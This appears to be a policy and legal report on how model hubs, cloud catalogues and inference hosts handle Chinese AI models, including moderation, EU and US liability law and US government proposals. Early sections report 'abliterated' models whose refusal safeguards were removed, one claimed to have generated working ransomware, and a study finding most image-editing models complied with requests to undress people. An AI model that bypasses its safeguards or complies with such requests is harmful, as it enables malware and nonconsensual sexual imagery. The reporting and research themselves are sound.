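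In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration means finding and removing the small part of a model's internal machinery that makes it refuse requests. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, with conditions for access, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Audnai claims that the GLM model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

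In July, over 6,500 models on the site carried tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Whether the policy covers them is debatable. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and plenty of legitimate users dislike refusals. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves but thinks distributing ready-made models on this scale is different. A policy that bans models "designed" for attacks doesn't settle whether these models are allowed, because the uploader chooses how to describe the design.

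The models in these examples are altered versions of Chinese models, but the original developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, did not upload them. A rule aimed at those developers would therefore not cover the account holders who removed the safeguards.

### Image tools on Hugging Face's own machines

The most detailed test of Hugging Face's moderation concerns Spaces, small demonstration programs that anyone can use in a web browser. Hugging Face supplies the computing for many of them, so for those it is an inference host as well as a hub. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined whether people could use Spaces to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin work for AI Forensics, a research group that investigates technology platforms.

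They first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of nearly 500 Spaces, about 3% contained a check on the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of the checks used a free component from the image generator Stable Diffusion that detects and withholds explicit pictures.

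Missing checks would matter less if the models themselves refused. The researchers gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked once, in plain words, for the same picture topless, and seven complied.

For the last part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and recorded what people typed. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

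- 73% of the requests, or roughly 790, were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable, such as a celebrity.

It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound, although the researchers call it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count as a different request. People who only want a background removed also have many better-known tools, so the visitors to an obscure free Space may not be typical. The researchers also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The finding about safeguards is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who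 visited.

The main source for Hugging Face's response is a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on 30 July. She cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and argued that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. She asked the company to provide, by 20 August, details of any attempts at such filtering or scanning and the number of Spaces it had removed. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission was also examining the findings.

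The technical objection is believable for all 1.5 million Spaces, since each runs its author's own code, but it is much weaker for a few hundred popular image editors. Hugging Face could require their authors to add the nudity filter that some Spaces already use, though this would also block sexual images that everyone involved had agreed to.

### What developers disclose

Hugging Face's template for model cards, the pages that describe models, asks for test results and for known risks and limitations, but developers can leave these out. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models on the site in June 2024 for *Responsible AI in the OSS*. About 15.9% had any evaluation documented, and 2.2%, or around 10,000 models, had risks documented.

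These shares count a student's experiment and a famous laboratory's flagship equally, so they don't show how well developers document the models that most people use. Among 7,902 better-documented models, developers who reported evaluations were much more likely to report risks as well. But among 789 models in a public performance ranking, higher-scoring models were less likely to come with any account of their risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competing for rank gives developers little reason to publicise weaknesses. In an earlier survey by Hugging Face, people also considered the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card to fill in.

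A buyer who wants to know whether a Chinese model is safe will therefore often find no safety information on its page. The same is true of most American models and of the thousands of repackaged versions whose makers may never have tested them.

### What the clouds say they tested

Cloud companies have fewer models to check than Hugging Face, and their customers pay them. When Microsoft added the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it announced that the model had undergone safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Microsoft states in its current documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly.

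Both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second a whole class. But a customer who remembers the first could easily assume that Microsoft tests everything in its catalogue. The two classes are also hard to tell apart from outside, since few engineers choosing Kimi K3 in Foundry would check whether Microsoft or Fireworks counts as the seller.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added six Chinese models to Bedrock in February 2026, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) promotes their strong performance and low cost. For one of the six, AWS's *Kimi K2.5* gives technical details and refers readers to a separate card for how the model was developed and how well it performs. It also lists 27 January 2027 as the earliest date the model could be retired. Business customers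 value such dates, which a legal duty to withdraw a model at short notice would disrupt.

Moonshot also sells its own services through Amazon's online marketplace for business software, where AWS displays a disclaimer that vendors are responsible for their product descriptions. Amazon took a similar position on dog collars and hoverboards sold in its online store.

### The price of listing Kimi K3

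In August 2026 Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on their clouds. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, described the talks as early and the outcome as uncertain.

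Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* lists data access and the auditing of token use as unresolved, along with the revenue split. A developer paid by the token wants to check the count, but the records needed to check it could reveal a good deal about the cloud provider's customers.

Amazon's listing of K3 in September settled part of this. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* called it the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the three largest global clouds for a share of revenue, but named only Amazon among them. 吕 also reported a similar deal with Alibaba's cloud. Neither source gave the percentage Amazon agreed to pay.

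A cloud provider can use such a deal to press for safety tests, but it loses income if it refuses the model. The issues reported from the talks were money and data, which suggests that safety testing was not a major source of disagreement, though the full contracts are private.

### How well voluntary rules have worked

Speed is the best argument for letting platforms set the rules. Hugging Face began responding to GPT-4chan within days, before it had a policy to apply, and its discretionary clause allows it to act on a new kind of harm as soon as someone notices it. Legislators are slower. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023 about models for making sexual deepfakes, but the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect only in December 2026.

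Platforms may also understand their users better than a regulator would. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes how staff weigh the tensions in each case and discuss them with the rest of the company and the community. That approach is sensible for a hacking tool that security professionals use to test their own systems, because a blunt legal ban might remove it along with a ransomware generator.

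But case-by-case judgement has produced decisions that outsiders can't predict or explain. The Xi and Biden models got different treatment, as did near-identical versions of GLM-5.3. These examples may be unrepresentative, because journalists write about the models that stay up and seldom hear about those that staff quietly delete. The removal figures that Hassan asked for would help correct that bias.

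A platform can also loosen its voluntary rules as quickly as it tightened them. Hugging Face users accept a new policy by continuing to use the site for ten days after the company posts it. Nvidia will be able to change the policy once it owns Hugging Face.

Civitai's ban on models of real people is the strictest of the voluntary measures here, and Civitai adopted it only after pressure from payment processors that could cut off its income. The processors had no such power over the volunteers on Discord, who needed only a free account on another hub to put thousands of the models back online.

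## What does existing law already require of hubs and hosts?

Hubs and hosts have legal obligations, but legislators designed most of the relevant law for posts, videos and parcels. It fits models badly, Gorwa and Veale explain, because a model can contain illegal content and is also a tool that people can use lawfully or unlawfully.

A model can contain content because it memorises some of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, the open model on which GPT-4chan was built, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so the right prompt can retrieve whole passages. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt can retrieve an illegal image from a model, the law should treat the model like a compressed file containing that image. Otherwise people could avoid liability by storing such images in weights. The harder cases involve things a model never stored in that form, such as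 a singer's voice or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. Whether those are illegal depends on the country and the area of law.

A model for writing malicious code, by contrast, may contain nothing illegal. A hub could judge it by its developer's intent, by what users have done with it, or by its capabilities. Gorwa and Veale compare these options to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Hubs' own rules mostly rely on intent.

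British law on child abuse images and terrorism already treats some tools as content. The ban on indecent images of children also covers data that someone could convert into a realistic fake photograph of this kind. Terrorism law covers information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Read literally, that could include any language model able to paraphrase a bomb-making manual.

Gorwa and Veale, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, concluded that hubs fit neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for AI. The final Act did little to change that. Inference hosts face more legal risk than hubs, mainly because of an EU product liability law that starts to apply in December 2026.

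### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access to keep this protection. EU countries may not require it to monitor everything it stores. A hub that stores uploaded weights fits the description of such a company well.

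Anyone can send a host a notice that explains why a particular item is illegal and where to find it. If a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as giving the host knowledge of it. The host must then decide what to do and tell the sender.

This works for a model whose page advertises sexual images of children. It works much less well for a notice warning that Kimi K3 could help somebody write ransomware, because the Digital Services Act relies on other laws to determine what is illegal, and a general-purpose model isn't illegal just because it is dangerous. But the Act defines illegal content broadly, to include information connected with an unlawful activity, such as the sale of a banned product. Someone could therefore argue in a notice that a model is illegal because its developer has ignored another EU law.

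Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. They point out that user counts are a poor measure of a hub's influence, since a few thousand developers can put a downloaded model into products that millions of people use.

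The Act requires platforms to check the identity of traders where consumers can conclude contracts with businesses through the platform. Someone could argue that a hobbyist who accepts Alibaba's licence on Hugging Face has concluded such a contract. Even if a court agreed, the hub would only have to verify companies such as Alibaba, whose identity is already known. It would not have to verify an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a model with its safeguards removed, because that person is not a trader.

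German enforcement has so far focused on procedure. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which enforces the Act in Germany, reported that it had opened 42 proceedings and closed 14. Most concerned poor systems for receiving notices, explaining decisions and handling complaints, along with marketplaces' checks on traders. A hub could meet all of these procedural requirements and still host thousands of models that lack safeguards.

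An inference host has a weaker claim to protection. It usually chooses the weights itself, and its own processors produce the answers, so neither the weights nor the answers are clearly information stored at a user's request. If a customer uploads a privately trained model for the host to run, the protection probably covers the stored file. Hugging Face can make a similar argument for Spaces, since it stores and runs those programs at their authors' request. Even without this protection, a host is liable for a harmful answer only if the injured person shows that the host broke some other law.

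### Berlin's notice about the DeepSeek app

The clearest test of notice and action against a foreign AI product concerned DeepSeek's chatbot app, which sends users' questions, chat histories and uploaded files to servers in China. DeepSeek has no office in the EU, but EU data protection law applied because it was offering the app to people in Germany, in German. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful, or withdraw the app from German app stores, but it refused.

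On 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined DeepSeek instead. The Spokesman-Review reports that she decided against it because she could not have enforced a fine in China.

Apple and Google both declined to block the app, according to the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The authority planned to challenge the refusals through the companies' internal complaint systems and said it could then turn to an outside dispute-settlement body, which cannot impose a binding decision.

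A notice, even from a regulator, obliges a platform to make a decision but not to agree. Apple and Google risk losing their protection from liability if a court later finds the app illegal, but that risk is distant. This was also a difficult case for notice and action, because an app store could hardly tell from a quick review that Chinese law gives DeepSeek's users too little protection. The commissioner had to explain why at length. A published court judgment against DeepSeek would have made refusing to act on the notice much riskier.

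The same notice would have failed against a hub that stored DeepSeek's weights. Someone who runs those weights at home sends nothing to China, and a customer who uses them on Azure sends prompts to Microsoft. The authority objected to where the data went, so it would have needed a different legal ground to have the weights removed.

### Providers under the AI Act

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page don't support treating a hub as the importer or distributor of a Chinese model under the EU's AI Act if the hub offers only the model's weights. Importers and distributors supply AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A large language model that is not yet part of such a product is a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act gives duties for those models to the provider and, where there is one, its authorised representative. The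 law firm Freshfields notes that the Act's category for professional users also covers systems and not general-purpose models.

A hub could still count as a distributor of complete AI systems, though Gorwa and Veale warned that this reading would clash with the legal protection for hosts. Once they apply, the checks the Act requires of importers and distributors will in any case cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as some recruitment software.

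The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that uploads its own model to someone else's repository remains the provider. Uploading the model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and so does offering it there through a cloud service. Alibaba is therefore the provider of a Qwen model it uploads to Hugging Face, whether or not it has an office in Europe.

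According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative, keeping the technical documentation and informing companies that build on the model, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A smaller open model from Shenzhen can therefore reach European developers without anyone in the EU being responsible for it. For most consumer goods, the EU closed this gap with its rules on responsible persons.

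The exemption is narrower than the everyday use of "open source" suggests. The Commission excludes licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses or charge for use above a certain scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to make such an agreement, so K3 appears not to qualify, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Moonshot would then need an EU representative and full documentation. A hub that listed K3 would not have to check whether Moonshot had either.

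Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, though those with models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says the Commission can also order recalls. A developer in Beijing might ignore both fines and recalls, and the Commission would then depend on hubs and clouds to withdraw the model. Gorwa and Veale point to a separate EU regulation on market surveillance that lets authorities order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate. That regulation could be an effective way to reach a hub, but it is less clear that it covers weights alone, because national authorities mainly supervise AI systems while the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

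A foreign developer can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the EU in its distribution terms. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. The guidelines don't address a host that only offers the excluded model through an API, the connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model. Such a host didn't develop the model and may not have built it into anything, so it doesn't fit the definition of a provider well.

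The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which is 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the uploaders of the "abliterated" GLM models would normally not be providers. The Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes systemic risk however little compute it takes, but its compute test supports the opposite conclusion. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

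### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability for defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026; a correction in May moved the date forward by one day. The date of a product's first release determines which rules apply, so Kimi K3 stays under the 1985 rules for as long as hubs keep the original version online.

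The European Union's new directive expressly treats software as a product. Its introductory clauses apply this to software on a device, in the cloud or sold as a service, but exclude information and "the mere source code of software". A court may well treat a file of weights as part of the software, because the weights determine nearly everything the program does. A developer might argue that the file is only information, since it does nothing until a program loads it. An inference host would struggle to make that argument, because it sells access to a working program.

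The manufacturer is liable first. If it is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from an importer or an authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a company that provides services such as storage and dispatch can be liable, though this wording fits physical goods better than downloads.

The directive's rules for distributors could matter a great deal to companies that sell access to Chinese models. An injured person can ask a distributor to name a liable business in the EU or the distributor that supplied it. A distributor that cannot do so within a month is itself liable. Giving the address of a developer in Beijing is not enough. If Microsoft sold a new Chinese model through Fireworks, it could perhaps name Fireworks as its supplier, and the injured person would then ask Fireworks the same question. A router that sells access to the model could be a distributor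 too.

A host faces a greater risk of liability if it is the first to offer a foreign model in the EU, because it may then be the importer, and an importer cannot avoid liability by naming someone else. If it sells the model under its own brand, it counts as a manufacturer. Hosts can reduce the risk by insisting that the developer appoint an EU representative, who would probably be liable as well. The AI Act's open-source exemption makes this harder, since it excuses many developers from appointing one.

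Hubs have better defences. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and putting such software on an open repository does not normally count as placing it on the market. Hugging Face is a business, so a claimant could dispute whether its hosting is non-commercial. But under the Council of the European Union (2024) text, a platform acting as a mere intermediary is liable like a distributor only if an average consumer would think that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product, and if it also failed to name a responsible business in the EU. Hugging Face shows the uploader's name on every model page, so consumers are unlikely to think that it supplies the model.

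The open-source exclusion probably would not help a company such as Alibaba. Under the directive, free supply can still be commercial, for example in a sponsorship campaign, and a cloud company has commercial reasons to give away models. If a hobbyist's model is non-commercial, a business that builds it into a paid product is liable for the model's defects.

Removing a model's safeguards may also count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever removed them a manufacturer. The directive sets no minimum amount of compute for a modification to count. Someone who uploads an abliterated GLM and acts commercially could therefore be a manufacturer under this directive without being a provider under the AI Act. The injured person would still have to find the uploader, who may not have given a real name.

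The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination, and businesses cannot claim. A hospital shut down by ransomware would get nothing under it. A patient injured as a result could claim, but would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. It would still be hard to persuade a judge that a general-purpose model is defective because a criminal used it effectively in an attack.

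### Section 230 and hosted answers

The United States has no close equivalent to these EU laws. Apart from the federal government's national security powers, the main legal risk for a hub or host there is a lawsuit after someone is harmed.

Section 230 is the obvious defence, but it covers only material from "another information content provider". Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that this term includes anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. The defence does not apply to federal crimes, intellectual property claims or sex trafficking laws.

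In the US, a hub has a good argument under Section 230 that weights uploaded by Zhipu are Zhipu's information. A claimant would reply that the lawsuit is about what the model does, not about anything Hugging Face published. The judges in Amazon's dog-collar case accepted a similar distinction, allowing the claim over a defective product while blocking others. American courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997 that Section 230 protection survives a complaint, so Hugging Face might keep it even after someone reported a harmful model. In the EU, a host can lose its protection by ignoring a well-founded notice.

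The argument is weaker for an inference host, because its own processors generate the answer. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that AI generates. A host could respond that it only ran someone else's unaltered weights on a customer's prompt, and so contributed nothing to what made the answer harmful. That response seems more reasonable from a company that serves Kimi K3 unchanged than from one that has retrained it.

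Courts have had little chance to decide whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. Tran wrote in April 2026 that no company had seriously relied on it in a case about such text. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false story linking him to embezzlement, the company won under ordinary defamation law. Tran thinks AI companies are avoiding a ruling that model outputs are not speech, because they could then lose constitutional protection as well. They may also simply prefer a defence they expect to win.

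### Products, services and reasonable care

Strict liability in the US generally applies to products, not services, and judges have often treated a product as something tangible. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers that test outdated. She would have courts classify AI as a product because it can cause serious harm on a very large scale. Her approach could cover both downloaded and hosted models, whereas a test based on form might treat a downloaded model file as a product and a hosted model's answers as a service.

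In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who took his own life argued that a chatbot's design was defective. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the case to proceed, including claims against Google, which had supplied the chatbot company with cloud computing. The ruling did not establish that either company was at fault, but it shows that a company supplying the technology behind someone else's chatbot is not guaranteed an early dismissal.

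Even if a model is a product, "strict liability" for its design is less strict than the name suggests. Sharkey explains that most courts weigh a design's benefits against its risks, and judge warnings by whether they were reasonable. A claimant would therefore look for a precaution the company could have taken, such as an inference host filtering prompts or answers. A hub that only stores a file did not design it, but someone suing over one of Hugging Face's Spaces could point to the lack of a nudity filter.

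Sharkey also relies on a 2019 Supreme Court case in which a manufacturer sold turbines without asbestos and others later added asbestos parts. The Court held that the manufacturer could have a duty to warn the workers. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to act if it learns that people are retraining it on child abuse material. This reasoning puts responsibility mainly on the original developer, who may be beyond the reach of the courts. It would apply less easily to a hub, which knows far less about the model than a turbine maker knows about its turbines.

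Negligence liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so it avoids the argument over products and services. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away as open source should not protect the developer, though many people assume it does. He compares this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits because their work benefited the public. Choi argues that releasing a free model still calls for reasonable care, even though the model can be very useful to society.

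His argument seems right, since even a charity that runs a free bus service has to maintain the brakes. But the argument leaves open how much care is reasonable for a volunteer who can't afford extensive tests and can't recall a model once people have copied it. A claimant must also show that the lack of care caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal altered the model and then used it in an attack. Hugging Face has more money than a volunteer and can remove a listing, so a court could expect more care from it, especially after a specific warning. But Section 230 might end a case against Hugging Face before the court considered whether the company had been careful.

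In March 2026 the White House sought to limit some of this liability by recommending that Congress stop states from holding AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran points out that a chatbot's bad design is hard to separate from a user's misconduct, because both shape its answers. The recommendation refers to developers, so Congress would have to decide whether to include hubs and hosts.

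### Whether weights are speech

A law that forced hubs to remove models could also violate the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers share and study weights too, so hubs can reasonably argue that publishing them is speech. The counterargument is that no person writes weights number by number, and hardly anyone can read them.

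Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly expressive, but found that the order targeted the program's function. A rule against distributing a model built to write ransomware would have a good chance of being upheld under that reasoning, while a rule against models that criticise the government would almost certainly be struck down.

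Rules based on where a model was developed are harder to assess. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it upheld a law under which app stores could not distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on the app's collection of data about Americans. An American company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data to China, so a ban on such models would need a different justification.

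The *Garcia* judge was not ready to treat a chatbot's answers as speech either, finding that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" qualified. If other courts agree, the government could regulate inference hosts more freely, whether or not publishing the weights is speech.

### China's registration rule

China mainly regulates public generative AI services rather than model files. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Research and internal company use are exempt. ModelScope can therefore store a model without registering it as a public chatbot, although other rules on illegal content still apply.

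In China, a company that turns downloaded weights into a public chatbot has to register. A 2024 technical document for these assessments also requires a service built on another developer's model to use one already registered with the authorities. This makes it very difficult to launch a public service openly based on an unregistered foreign model, even if Chinese engineers can download and study it. The Chinese company offering the service has to deal with the regulator, so the foreign developer's absence matters much less than in Europe.

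### Duties by type of intermediary

| Intermediary | EU content rules | EU AI Act | EU product liability | US lawsuits | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Must consider notices; no general duty to monitor | Not the provider of models that others upload | Unlikely to be liable for free downloads under the uploader's name | Section 230 probably blocks many claims | No service registration for storage alone |
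| Inference host | Protection doubtful for answers, stronger for customers' stored files | Not usually the provider of an unchanged model | Liable as a distributor if it cannot name an EU business or its supplier; sometimes liable as the importer | Section 230 doubtful; negligence and possibly product claims | Must register public services that could influence opinion |
| Cloud catalogue | Must consider notices about others' listings; trader checks if consumers can buy | Not usually the provider of others' models | Distributor if it sells access; manufacturer if it uses its own brand | Depends on whether it lists, runs or alters the model | Same rule if it offers a public service |
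| Router | Protection uncertain | Not usually the provider | May be a distributor if it sells access | Section 230 uncertain for AI answers | Same rule if it offers a public service |

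## What has the US government considered requiring for Chinese models?

Ordinary American law does not make a host liable for a model just because the model is Chinese. In 2025, the White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The White House dropped the idea, and in late November 2026 private companies could still host and use Chinese models freely.

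### The drafts of 2025

The order would have required hosts to promise in advance that a model was secure, which is stricter than the rule California's courts apply to Amazon, which has to pay if a product turns out to be defective. Microsoft can test a model and isolate the computers it runs on, but it can't prove that the model will never do anything harmful, so its lawyers might well have advised against making the promise. For cautious companies, the order would then have amounted to a ban on hosting such models.

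The order's reach would have depended on how it defined "hosting" and "breach." If "hosting" meant running a model for customers, the order would have covered Fireworks and Microsoft but not Hugging Face's storage of files. A "breach" usually means that someone broke into a system or data leaked out, so a host might have owed nothing to the victims of a criminal who used the model's answers. The president also can't create a new right to sue by executive order alone, and would have needed to rely on a power that Congress had already granted.

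Officials discussed three other measures that year. In the summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese AI labs' models without forbidding it. Commerce also considered adding several of these labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with US goods or technology.

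Axios reports that officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. It names Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has since left, as a key voice. David Sacks, who advises the White House from outside, made a related argument publicly in July 2026, writing that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration a plan to ban open models.

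Reuters' sources gave a different reason for the missing Entity List additions in a June 2026 report, which Malay Mail carried as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. A committee of officials from several departments had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but Commerce never published the additions. It had added no one since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, reportedly feared that listing Chinese companies would raise tensions with Beijing. If that fear was the main obstacle, Commerce could list DeepSeek quickly once relations worsened, because the committee has already approved it.

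Members of Congress focused mostly on the government's own use of Chinese AI. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) describes the No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025 that would have kept Chinese models out of federal agencies and required a public list of them. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a complete ban on importing AI technology from China that January, but it did not advance.

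The measure that became law was narrower. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI systems from DeepSeek, from High Flyer (the investment firm behind it) or from certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

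Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions in July 2026. By then, several opponents of the earlier drafts had left, and the administration's security hawks had more influence. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios to expect something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, threats of Entity List additions, and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. This forecast has been fairly accurate so far.

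Officials also had a new complaint, about how Moonshot had built K3 rather than what it might do. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused the company of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that crossed the line into theft.

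Representative Bill Huizenga had already drafted a bill with a similar threat in April. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and consider both penalties for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from anyone's model and credits its own innovations. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Moonshot introduced K3 five weeks later. In that time, a lab could use new examples to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly train one of K3's size from scratch. When a reporter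 asked OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT, he said it was too early to tell.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September, the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026) accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through grey-market resellers that hid who was querying the models. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

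That could be true even if Lambert is right, since Moonshot may have collected the data too late to make much difference. Some of the advisory's details are also wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but these slips make it harder to trust their claims without seeing it.

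Even if the accusation is correct, it is an odd reason to regulate hosts, because a copied model is no more dangerous to a cloud's customers than an original with the same abilities. The agencies also direct their main advice to American developers, who should detect suspicious accounts and share what they learn with clouds and routers. Just Security argues that companies should take complaints of theft to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. That may not work for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015, in a case about digital models of teeth, that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet.

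The White House's August framework for advanced AI left hosts' responsibilities unsettled. It lets companies submit closed models for government review, and one clause bars any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models such as K3 and expected a separate fight over access and procurement.

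### Export controls and sanctions

The Entity List controls what Americans send to a listed company, but an American host of a Chinese model is mostly receiving material. Axios therefore overstates the list's effect when it describes a designation as effectively cutting off unlicensed American access to a lab.

Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but US companies have still offered and used its models. Amazon added one to Bedrock in February 2026, Cursor and Windsurf built its models into their coding tools, and Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

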